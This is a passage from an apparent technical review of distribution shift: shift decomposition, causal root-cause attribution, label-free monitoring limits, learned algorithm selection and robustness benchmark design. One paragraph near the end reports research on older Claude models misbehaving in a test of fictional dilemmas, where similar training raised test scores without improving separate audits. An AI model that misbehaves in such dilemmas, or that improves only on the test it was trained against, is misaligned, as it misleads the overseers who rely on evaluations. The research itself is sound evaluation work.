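The researchers tested DISDE on employment predictions in three cases where they knew what had changed. In the first, they left education out of the data to create a Y|X-shift between West Virginia and Maryland. In the other two, they trained the model only or mostly on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The table shows how many points of accuracy DISDE attributed to each term.

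| Source and target | X-shift, source to shared | Y\|X-shift | X-shift, shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only young people to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Mostly young people to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

DISDE identified the right kind of shift in each case, with standard errors of about one point or less. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In the second case, collecting data on all ages raised it from 66% to 73%, and in the third, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80%.

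The third case also shows that the two X-shift terms do not reliably indicate which remedy will work. The last term was larger, which would normally suggest collecting data, but reweighting worked well because the source data already included some older people. The researchers acknowledge that the division between the two terms is partly arbitrary.

In their other test, the researchers used DISDE to explain a failure of DANN, which trains a network's features to have the same distribution in every domain. On satellite images, DANN was no more accurate than ERM on the target. The researchers applied DISDE to each network's features φ rather than the raw images.

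| Method | φ-shift, source to shared | Y\|φ-shift | φ-shift, shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

DANN cut the loss from shifted features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the same features now corresponded to different labels in source and target, which caused a loss of 5.3 points. This is good evidence for the mismatch explanation of weak benchmark results, because DANN did what it was designed to do, but the constraint φ ⊥ E was probably wrong for the data.

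DISDE compares only two distributions at a time, and it does not apply to scores that are not simple averages over examples, such as worst-group accuracy. It also does not explain why P(X) or P(Y|X) changed.

### Tracing the change to a mechanism

A developer can use a causal graph to find out why performance changed. Each variable in the graph has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. The developer replaces the source mechanisms with the target ones and measures how each replacement affects performance.

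The effect can depend on the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new scanner alone costs a model 4 points, a new annotator alone costs 6, and both together cost 14. The scanner accounts for 4 points if it changes first and 8 if it changes second, so its average is 6. The annotator's average is 8. These averages are Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. For n mechanisms, the formula is

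$$\phi_i = \sum_{I \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|I|!\,(n-|I|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\Delta_{I \cup \{i\}} - \Delta_I\big]$$

where N is the set of all mechanisms and Δ_I is the loss of performance when only the mechanisms in I have changed. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) notes that the method takes the correctness of the causal graph as given.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied this approach to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Their data came from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. Because nobody has scans in which only one mechanism changed, they estimated the effect of each change by reweighting the source data. They measured performance with the Dice score, the overlap between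 the predicted and annotated outlines.

With a new annotator, the annotation mechanism accounted for an average of 7.4 points of the change in performance and image acquisition for 1.6. At a new centre, acquisition accounted for an average of 6.5 points and annotation for 2.6. These results suggest standardising the annotations in the first case and harmonising the scanners in the second. The averages fit the changes the researchers had deliberately made, but individual results varied by 6 to 9 points around them, so a diagnosis for a single hospital would be much less certain. Gordaliza and colleagues have not yet tested the method on simulated data where the true contributions are known.

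Some apparent shifts are software faults, which need a repair rather than a robust model. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the causal graph to include the data pipeline, the model and the business decisions that follow. Its example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. If recorded customer activity falls and the customers' ages have also changed, a different mix of customers may explain the fall. If their ages are the same, the cause may be a failed data-processing job or an unrecorded change in behaviour.

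The proposed search first finds the responsible subsystem, then the faulty component, and extends to outside causes only if it finds no internal fault. It can end without identifying a cause. Leest and colleagues describe this as a research agenda and have not tested it. A company would have to draw and maintain the map.

### Finding the subgroup where the model fails

A developer without a causal graph can instead look for the people affected by the shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. This small difference could hide a serious failure for some group of patients.

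Their method, called SHIFT, uses two stages of statistical tests. The first stage tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup A has lost more than a tolerated amount τ. For a Y|X-shift, the test looks for a subgroup with

$$E_Q[R_Q(X) - R_P(X) \mid X \in A] > \tau$$

and a similar test covers X-shifts. If the first stage finds such a subgroup, the second tests whether a change in only a few variables can explain the loss. For instance, the relation between one medication and readmission may have changed while everything else stayed the same.

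SHIFT needs outcomes from both hospitals, and an expert has to set τ and the minimum subgroup size in advance. It does not need a detailed causal graph, and it tests each proposed explanation as a hypothesis. However, it keeps every explanation that the second stage fails to reject. Tests on small samples rarely reject anything, so a developer with few labels may be left with many candidates. Singh and colleagues leave an expert to decide which is the real cause.

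*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) also looks for a small number of variables responsible for the shift. Its method updates the source model using as few features as possible to recover the performance lost on the target. The result is easy to interpret if the Y|X-shift involves only a few features, as the method assumes, but a change spread over many features would violate that assumption.

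*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) needs neither labels nor a causal graph because it explains a change in a model's average prediction instead of its loss. It divides people into subgroups with a decision tree and uses Shapley values to measure the effect of each change in the subgroups' proportions. For example, a bank's model may approve more loans mainly because fewer employed applicants earn under $50,000.

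In a test on breast cancer data, the average predicted probability of malignancy fell by 25 percentage points between the earliest cases and later ones. One tree in the model accounted for nearly all of the fall, and a single change in the cells accounted for most of it. Without labels, however, this analysis could not show whether the lower predictions were right.

### The limits of unlabelled data

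*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that no label-free monitor can detect a pure Y|X-shift. Any statistic T(X) that such a monitor computes depends only on the inputs. If P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of T(X), even if P(Y|X) changes. The same is true of the model's predictions and confidence, because a fixed model computes both from X. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves the same limit for models that score how likely each prediction is to be wrong. No combination of those scores can detect a pure Y|X-shift better than chance.

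Nguyen and colleagues tested how this limit affects a detector for tabular foundation models. Their detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on some labelled source rows while contradicting its earlier predictions on a batch of unlabelled target rows. If the batch resembles the source, these goals conflict and the loss on the labelled rows stays high. If the batch is different enough, the model can achieve both, so an unusually low loss triggers an alarm.

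They created a Y|X-shift in ten datasets by swapping the class labels and leaving the inputs unchanged, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. They also created label shifts by changing how often each class appeared. The table shows results for four of the datasets. The middle columns give the probability that the detector rates a target batch as more suspicious than an ordinary source batch, so 0.5 is chance.

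| Dataset | No shift | Label shift | Y\|X-shift | Points of accuracy lost to Y\|X-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 64.9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98.2 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 82.7 |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87.2 |

On nine of the ten datasets, the score under the Y|X-shift was within 0.03 of the score with no shift. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling procedure also slightly changed the inputs. The detector scored at least 0.92 for label shift on seven datasets. It missed the label shift in Bank Marketing because the classes there have similar inputs, so changing their frequencies hardly changes P(X).

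Swapping every label is an extreme test, and its result could be derived mathematically beforehand. Less drastic changes can also go unnoticed. In a test on fraud data, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gradually relabelled fraudulent cases as legitimate, lowering the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% to 0.2% without changing the inputs. The monitoring system raised no alarm in any of five periods. Many real Y|X-shifts are accompanied by input changes that a monitor can detect, but a developer can't rely on this.

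Label-free monitors also raise alarms about harmless shifts. In the natural shift that Nguyen and colleagues used for Adult Income, the model was 9.4 points more accurate on the target than on the source, yet 12 of the 15 rival detectors raised an alarm every time. CALD raised no alarm there, but on Bank Marketing it nearly always raised one when accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, which the researchers counted as harmless. A second version of CALD, which also requires the model's confidence to fall, raised no alarm on 83% of harmless batches, up from 50%, but detected slightly fewer harmful ones (77%, down from 80%). This version works only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

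Labels make detection much easier. With 70 randomly chosen target labels, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a rise in error from 10% to 20% about three times in four. But *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* cites a 2023 result that no detector based on loss alone can find every Y|X-shift. For example, a model may get worse for one group and better for another, so its average loss stays the same.

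### Training a model to choose the algorithm

The methods above diagnose a shift but leave the developer to choose a remedy. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) tried to automate that choice. They trained a selector that takes a description of a training set and predicts which of five algorithms will have the lowest worst-group error, before anyone trains a model on the data.

The candidate methods are ERM, Group DRO, oversampling (repeating examples from rare groups), undersampling (discarding examples from common groups) and a form of logit adjustment that requires a larger margin for rare groups. Each task has two classes and one attribute with two values, which makes four groups.

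The selector receives up to six descriptors. Three of them measure imbalances. Take 100 photographs, of which 45 show cows on grass, 5 cows on sand, 10 camels on grass and 40 camels on sand:

- The degree of spurious correlation is the share of photographs in which animal and background match, (45 + 40)/100 = 0.85.
- The degree of label shift is the share of cows, (45 + 5)/100 = 0.5.
- The degree of covariate shift is the share with grass, (45 + 10)/100 = 0.55.

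A value of 0.5 means no shift, because the test data contain all four groups equally often. The other descriptors are the number of training examples, the number of input dimensions (in the synthetic tasks only) and the "availability" of the attribute. Availability is how easily a model can learn the attribute compared with the label. For photographs, Jiang and Teney estimate it from how tightly a pre-trained network's features cluster by attribute and by class.

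To train the selector, the researchers built 9,240 small synthetic tasks and 720 from CelebA, a set of face photographs, with different combinations of these properties. They ran all five algorithms on each task and recorded which ones came within 5 percentage points of the lowest worst-group error. The CelebA tasks had 200 to 1,000 training images each and used pairs such as an open mouth as the label and lipstick as the attribute. The researchers trained the selector on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the rest. They also tested the CelebA selector, without retraining, on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

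The next table gives the average worst-group error when the algorithms trained a linear classifier on features from a pre-trained ResNet18 or CLIP network. The oracle picks the best of the five algorithms for each task.

| Choice of algorithm | CelebA, ResNet18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 44.9% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 24.5% |
| Learned selector | 47.7% | 39.1% | 39.0% | 27.2% |
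| Always undersampling | 49.8% | 41.6% | 40.1% | 28.3% |
| Always logit adjustment | 53.1% | 41.4% | 40.5% | 28.0% |
| Always oversampling | 52.4% | 45.8% | 45.1% | 33.2% |
| Always Group DRO | 52.5% | 45.7% | 45.0% | 33.4% |
| Always ERM | 57.8% | 49.1% | 47.1% | 35.6% |

The selector beat every fixed choice in all four columns. It also had lower errors than the simpler selection rules on coloured digits, office objects and two text datasets. With ResNet18, it chose a suitable algorithm in 75% of the CelebA tasks, compared with 28.5% for a random choice.

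However, much of the improvement over ERM doesn't require a selector. On CelebA with ResNet18, always undersampling reduced the error by 8.0 points compared with ERM, and the selector reduced it by a further 2.1. Better features made a bigger difference than better selection. Always undersampling with CLIP had an error of 41.6%, compared with 47.7% for the selector with ResNet18. Training the whole ResNet18 network, instead of only a linear classifier on top of it, reduced the selector's error to 34.8%.

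The absolute errors are also high. On CelebA with ResNet18, the best fixed choice was hardly better than a coin toss, which would be wrong about half the time in every group. On one text dataset, even the oracle's worst-group error was 53.7%. The choice of algorithm mattered less when Jiang and Teney repeated the CelebA experiment with error averaged over the groups. The selector's error was then 35.1%, compared with 36.6% for a random choice and 33.8% for the oracle.

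### The rules it learned

A decision tree did nearly as well as the neural network as a selector, with a worst-group error of 48.1%, and people can read its rules:

- If the shift is severe and the dataset is not too small, use undersampling.
- If the shift is large but there are few examples, use logit adjustment.
- Group DRO is more useful when the shift is fairly large and there are enough examples.
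- If the shift is mild, use ERM or oversampling.

The loss of data from undersampling explains the first two rules. If the smallest of four groups makes up 5% of the data, cutting every group to that size leaves 200 images from a dataset of 1,000, but only 40 from a dataset of 200. At some point this loss does more harm than the imbalance. The best method therefore depends on the kind and severity of the shift and on the amount of data.

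These interactions seem to matter. A linear selector, which cannot represent them, had an error of 49.6%, about the same as always undersampling. A selector that copied the best algorithms from the most similar training tasks had an error of 49.3%.

The selector does not depend heavily on attribute labels. When Jiang and Teney estimated the attributes by clustering the images within each class, the share of suitable choices with ResNet18 fell from 75.0% to 73.2% on CelebA and rose from 80.6% to 83.4% on MetaShift.

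The larger limitation is the narrow range of shifts tested. Every task had one binary attribute, and the researchers made nearly all the shifts by resampling existing datasets. They did not test the selector on the natural shifts in WILDS, but call doing so a crucial next step. They conjecture that a selector can work on shifts within the range it was trained on, but say there is no guarantee for its choices outside that range.

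Researchers in numerical optimisation also train models to choose algorithms, and their experience is a reason for caution. *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (2026) trained selectors on one set of test problems and applied them to others. On six-dimensional problems, the selectors did not generalise in most cases, though one transfer succeeded. Training on all the problem sets together worked better.

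### Is a learned selector a universal method?

OOD-Chameleon's selector and five algorithms together form a single procedure that turns a training set into a model. This procedure outperformed each of the five algorithms across many combinations of shifts, and the developer did not have to diagnose the shifts by hand. This result could seem to refute the case against universal methods.

But the selector beat the fixed choices only because different algorithms suited different tasks, which is what advocates of shift-specific methods claim. It also assumes that the target contains the four groups in equal numbers, as the test data always do. Its descriptors come from the training data alone and measure a shift only relative to that balanced target. The developer still has to decide whether worst-group performance is the right goal, since balancing can lower average accuracy if the background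 remains informative.

The impossibility results also apply to the whole procedure. In the two-city example, the training data are the same for both targets, so the selector would choose the same algorithm and produce the same model. A selector trained on tasks with missing columns would also need information about the target. Given only the Californian income table, it would make the same recommendation for South Dakota and Puerto Rico, although the English column made a real difference only in Puerto Rico.

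## What should a robustness benchmark contain?

Jiang and Teney's results depend on their balanced test data, and every comparison of robust methods similarly depends on its test data. A benchmark's designer chooses how the target differs from the source, and that choice can make the same method look excellent or useless. For several years, though, results on popular benchmarks suggested that this choice hardly mattered, because models that did better on the source also did better on most targets.

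### The case for simply training better models

Miller and colleagues established this pattern, called accuracy on the line, with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. The table shows how well a straight line predicted target accuracy for some of their shifts. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
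| CIFAR-10 photographs | A new test set made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera traps, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

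The lines have the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + b$$

where Φ⁻¹, the probit transform, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose a = 1 and b = −0.5. A model with 90% source accuracy then has 78% target accuracy, and one with 95% has 87%, so five extra points on the source bring nine on the target.

Miller and colleagues also varied the models' size, training time and amount of training data. These changes moved models along the line but not off it. This suggested that developers should improve their ordinary models, and target accuracy would follow. The pattern also seemed to show that harmful spurious correlations were rare. A model that relied more on one would gain accuracy on the source and lose it on the target, so the line would slope downwards.

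Miller and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that it was unclear whether improving source accuracy was the only, or even the best, way to improve target accuracy, and they reported exceptions such as tissue slides and some kinds of artificial noise. In a large study, Wenzel and colleagues went further and advised practitioners to focus mainly on reducing source error (quoted in Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*).

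### When a shift leaves the shortcut useful

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the upward slope is an artefact of the test data. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is supposed to test robustness to spurious correlations but its shift doesn't make those correlations harmful. On such a benchmark, a model that uses every correlation in the training data also does best on the target. This would help explain why ERM did so well on DomainBed.

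Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that detects collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. If X-rays from a second hospital show the same pattern, the model will score well there too, but it may still miss undiagnosed patients, the ones it is meant to find.

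Let f_c be the best model that uses only causal features, and f_all the best source model that uses every feature. A benchmark can reveal harmful reliance on a shortcut if

$$\mathrm{acc}_P(f_{\text{all}}) > \mathrm{acc}_P(f_c) \quad\text{but}\quad \mathrm{acc}_Q(f_{\text{all}}) < \mathrm{acc}_Q(f_c)$$

According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), this kind of test requires the non-causal correlations to reverse in the target domain or become much weaker relative to the noise.

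Suppose a model tells cats from dogs using two numbers, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. In the source, each number averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The best source model adds the two numbers and predicts "cat" if the sum is positive. In the target, shape is unchanged, but the background number averages +m for cats and −m for dogs. The model's accuracy in the target is Φ((1 + m)/√2), while a model that uses only shape has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, for any m.

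| Background in the target | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the source (m = 1) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Somewhat weaker (m = 0.7) | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Much weaker (m = 0.2) | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| Reversed (m = −1) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The background becomes harmful only when m falls below about 0.41. At m = 0.7, the model that uses the background loses almost four points of accuracy but still beats the model that ignores the background. A drop in accuracy from source to target is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark tests for harmful shortcuts.

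Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced its own benchmark, had already listed gaps in the existing ones. Apart from the coloured digits, the DomainBed datasets contain no deliberate spurious correlations. The WILDS satellite task uses images from later years for testing rather than reversing an association from the training data. Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task contain spurious correlations but no unseen domains. The coloured digits have both but are too simple to represent real photographs.

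For new benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can break an established association in real data without any editing by researchers.

### Are real shifts mostly benign?

Defenders of the existing benchmarks can reply that the data come from real hospitals and cameras. If a correlation still holds in a new hospital, perhaps it was never spurious, and a benchmark that reversed it would test for a problem that does not arise in practice.

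In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) respond that a good average can hide harm to a large part of the target. Suppose model A has 80% source accuracy and model B has 90%. On three quarters of the target, A scores 82% and B scores 78%. On the remaining quarter, A scores 50% and B scores 90%. B is more accurate overall, at 81% to A's 74%, but less accurate on most of the target.

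Their method, OODSelect, searches for such subsets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each one classified correctly. The method then looks for a selection s of about S examples that minimises

$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathrm{acc}_P,\ \mathrm{acc}_Q^{\,s}) + \lambda\,(S - \lVert s\rVert_1)^2$$

The first term is the correlation between the models' source accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples, and the second keeps the selection close to the chosen size. The researchers then measured the correlation again on models not used in the search. The table shows the largest subset of each dataset whose correlation is about −0.3 or lower.

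| Dataset | Target examples | Subset with a reversed pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

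The correlation on the complete target sets was 0.86 for chest X-rays, 0.89 for Terra Incognita and 0.81 for PACS, so these three datasets look benign when researchers report only the average.

The subsets aren't just collections of difficult images, since the correlation was close to zero for the examples that models misclassified most often. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and in most subsets chosen for looking least like the source. The reversal on the chest X-rays also persisted when the check used different model architectures from the search.

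It is much less clear what the examples in each subset have in common. Among the chest X-rays, one category of lung-lining condition made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole target, a small difference for such a large reversal. Language and vision models gave inconsistent descriptions of the subsets. For PACS, where every target image is a sketch, the descriptions included "extreme weather conditions". OODSelect therefore gives good evidence that the average hides reversals, but weaker evidence that recognisable shortcuts cause them.

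Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships between source and target accuracy without selecting examples. They retrained the last layer of each of ten networks trained on tissue slides, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. They also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed classifiers in the same group to rely on different features. In many cases, target accuracy first rose with source accuracy, then fell as source accuracy kept rising. They also found inverse relationships, to differing degrees, on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, the training stage with the best source accuracy was usually not the one with the best target accuracy.

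They blame the way earlier studies sampled models for missing this. When they kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. They therefore recommend looking at the shape of the plot instead of assuming that it rises:

| Pattern as source accuracy increases | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
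| Target accuracy rises | The shift is mild, and source accuracy is a useful guide |
| Models have similar source accuracy but very different target accuracy | The source data do not determine which features to use |
| Target accuracy stays low | The shift is too severe for what models learned to transfer |
| Target accuracy falls | Some features that help on the source mislead on the target |

Whether a dataset shows accuracy on the line depends partly on which models researchers test, as the results for tissue slides show. Miller and colleagues found widely scattered target accuracies, Teney and colleagues found a downward slope, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found the usual upward slope on the complete target sets. A designer should therefore test a wide range of models before classifying a benchmark.

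None of this shows how often shortcuts become harmful in practice, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. A dataset with accuracy on the line can still be a good test of ordinary progress under mild shifts. It is misspecified only if people use it to judge protection against shortcuts. A suite of only reversed correlations would have the opposite fault of favouring models that ignore the background even where it is still informative.

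### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

Methods can rank differently even on benchmarks that all contain spurious correlations. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. DFR, or last-layer retraining, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++, a large set of photographs of objects in different settings. Across all the methods, accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

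Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- ERM failure: ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others.
- Discriminative power: different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark agrees with others that measure something similar, and agrees less with those that don't.

The third criterion requires a way to measure similarity. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that a spurious correlation adds to the task:

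$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Both models have the same architecture, but the first is trained with more weight on small groups. K is high if this reweighted model assigns much higher probability to the correct labels in the worst group than the second does. K therefore depends on how easily a model can learn the shortcut as well as how often the shortcut matches the label. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background in Waterbirds, and fell when they obscured the backgrounds with noise.

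The next table gives results for six benchmarks. The middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups with ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
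| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, fails all three criteria, while MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, fails only the third. The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Bell and colleagues consider a spread of 3.0 points across methods sufficient, but not 2.2 points.

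K also helps to explain the conflict between Waterbirds and NICO++. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which means that balancing the groups made the model worse on the worst group, so group imbalance is probably not the dataset's main difficulty. *NICO++* (2023) compared nine image datasets and reported that its own had the largest X-shift and the smallest Y|X-shift. The dataset is therefore a good test of whether a model can recognise familiar objects in new settings, but a poor test of DFR, which corrects the weight a model gives to a misleading feature.

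Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute K for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. On eight datasets, they compared this approach with Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with resampling to balance the groups, which had the best average over valid ones. Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the highest worst-group accuracy on four datasets and tied for the highest on a fifth.

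The advantage is small, however, and disappears on average. Over the eight datasets, choosing by the closest benchmark gives a mean worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for always using Group DRO and 72.3% for always using resampling. Most of the shortfall comes from MetaShift, where the recommended method scored 72.3% and resampling 80.0%. The closest benchmark to MetaShift was the coloured digits, whose K of 0.80 is far from MetaShift's 0.18. The advice may work better when a close match exists. It also requires group labels and relies on a single number, which cannot capture every way two problems differ.

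### How closely should training and test data be linked?

The designer of a benchmark chooses what the source and the target have in common. If they have the same distribution, the benchmark measures only ordinary generalisation. If nothing in the training data indicates what will change, as in the two-city example, a method can score well only by luck. Most useful benchmarks lie between these extremes, and their designers should state which relations stay fixed and how a method could identify them. In the coloured digits, for instance, the only evidence in the training data that colour is unreliable is that it matches the label slightly less often in one domain than in the other.

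#### Is the target learnable?

A low target score can result from the distribution shift or from a target that is hard for any model. To distinguish the two, Koh and colleagues compare source-trained models in WILDS with models trained on target data, or on a mixture of source and target data when there is too little target data.

In the multimodal results from Dong and colleagues, ERM scored similarly on HAC and on the sentiment task, but models trained on the target did far better on HAC. The relative regret was about 330% on HAC and only 39% on sentiment, so a method for handling shifts could improve on ERM much more on HAC.

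A source-trained model may be unable to match the score of a target-trained model. In city B, a model trained on local rents would be right for 90% of flats, but nothing in the source data identifies city B. A benchmark therefore also needs a reference that uses only the information available to the competing methods. This could be a model whose designer already knows which feature to ignore, or people who see the same examples, as in BREEDS.

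#### Target data in model selection

Both obvious ways of choosing hyperparameters distort the results. Choosing them by source accuracy can discard the most robust models, and Teney and colleagues criticise *Spawrious* for doing this. *Spawrious* reported no correlation between source and target accuracy, but it had tuned every method for source accuracy, so all of them scored 98% to 99% on the source data. With so little variation, the experiment could hardly have revealed a trade-off.

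Choosing settings by target accuracy uses information that a developer may not have and inflates scores by chance. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher tests each on a separate sample of 600 target images. The standard error is 2 points, so the best of the 20 will score nearly 64% on average. Using the same images for every setting would usually reduce this bias but not remove it.

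A better arrangement uses several target domains with the same kind of shift, some for choosing settings and others for the final test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also recommends testing each trained model on several domains, because a method is easier to tune to the test when there is only one. This still assumes that the developer will have a comparable domain for tuning, so the benchmark should report results with and without such a domain.

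#### Leakage through pre-training

Pre-training can expose a model to the target domain before the experiment begins. PACS and VLCS are too small to train large networks from scratch, so almost everyone starts from pre-trained weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* suggests reducing this leak by using weights from self-supervised training, which uses no human labels.

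The problem is greater for models trained on images from the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains within standard benchmarks were not well separated, and that CLIP scored highly on these benchmarks without task-specific training, possibly because its training data included the test data. The study instead fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on a broader collection with larger visual changes and different classes.

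Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues faced the same uncertainty. When they tested vision-language models without fine-tuning, the correlation on the subsets OODSelect found was positive again, at 0.62 or higher. They decline to call this robustness because the models may have trained on these public datasets, and neither the source nor the target is clearly the models' "training distribution". A benchmark can reduce this uncertainty by using images made after the model's training ended or by keeping the test set private.

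#### Training on cases like the test

Language models can have a similar problem when developers train them on examples that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to reduce misbehaviour by older Claude models in a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test to almost zero, even though this training looks quite different from the test, in which the model itself has to act.

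If they had used only the original test, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of similar training examples for a general change in behaviour. Whether a test measures a shift depends on the training data, so a fixed benchmark can lose its value as developers produce more data like it. A second test that doesn't resemble the training data helps guard against this. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) propose also checking question-answering models by comparing their scores on shifted data with specific failures documented in earlier work.

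### Naming, measuring and varying the shift

A benchmark's designer should name what changed between the source and the target and publish a measurement of it. Calling the target "a new hospital" leaves open whether the scanner, the patients or the diagnostic criteria changed. Separate figures for X-shift and Y|X-shift are a good start, but they can miss a reversed shortcut, such as a background that predicts one label in the source and a different one in the target. This counts as an X-shift if the photographs are sharp enough to determine the label, so the designer should also report how strongly the background predicts the label in both the source and the target.

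The strength of the shift matters as much as its type. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and found that specialised methods clearly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM relied entirely on the correlation and did worse than chance when it reversed. Testing only a mild correlation would have made the specialised methods look useless, and testing only an extreme one would have exaggerated their value.

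Shortcuts can also occur together. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) studied image models that could rely on texture, background and watermarks, and found that even methods designed to combat shortcuts struggled when several were present. A benchmark that tests one shortcut at a time would miss this failure.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) shows how to create named shifts from existing data. Its models predict how vehicles and pedestrians will move. One function describes each of about 45,000 driving scenes by a chosen property, such as how dangerous it is for the self-driving car, and a second function reserves the extreme scenes for testing. As a control, the researchers also split the same data at random. One test involved many irrelevant road users, which the researchers removed from the test scenes. A standard measure of prediction error was on average 19.6% higher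 on the test scenes than on the source scenes, compared with 0.4% higher with the random split.

Each model gets two scores. "Quality" compares the model's errors with those of a naive predictor that uses neither the road map nor data on other road users. "Stability" compares the model's errors with its own errors under the random split. The next table gives both scores for the test with irrelevant road users. Higher scores are better.

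| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.46 | 0.82 |
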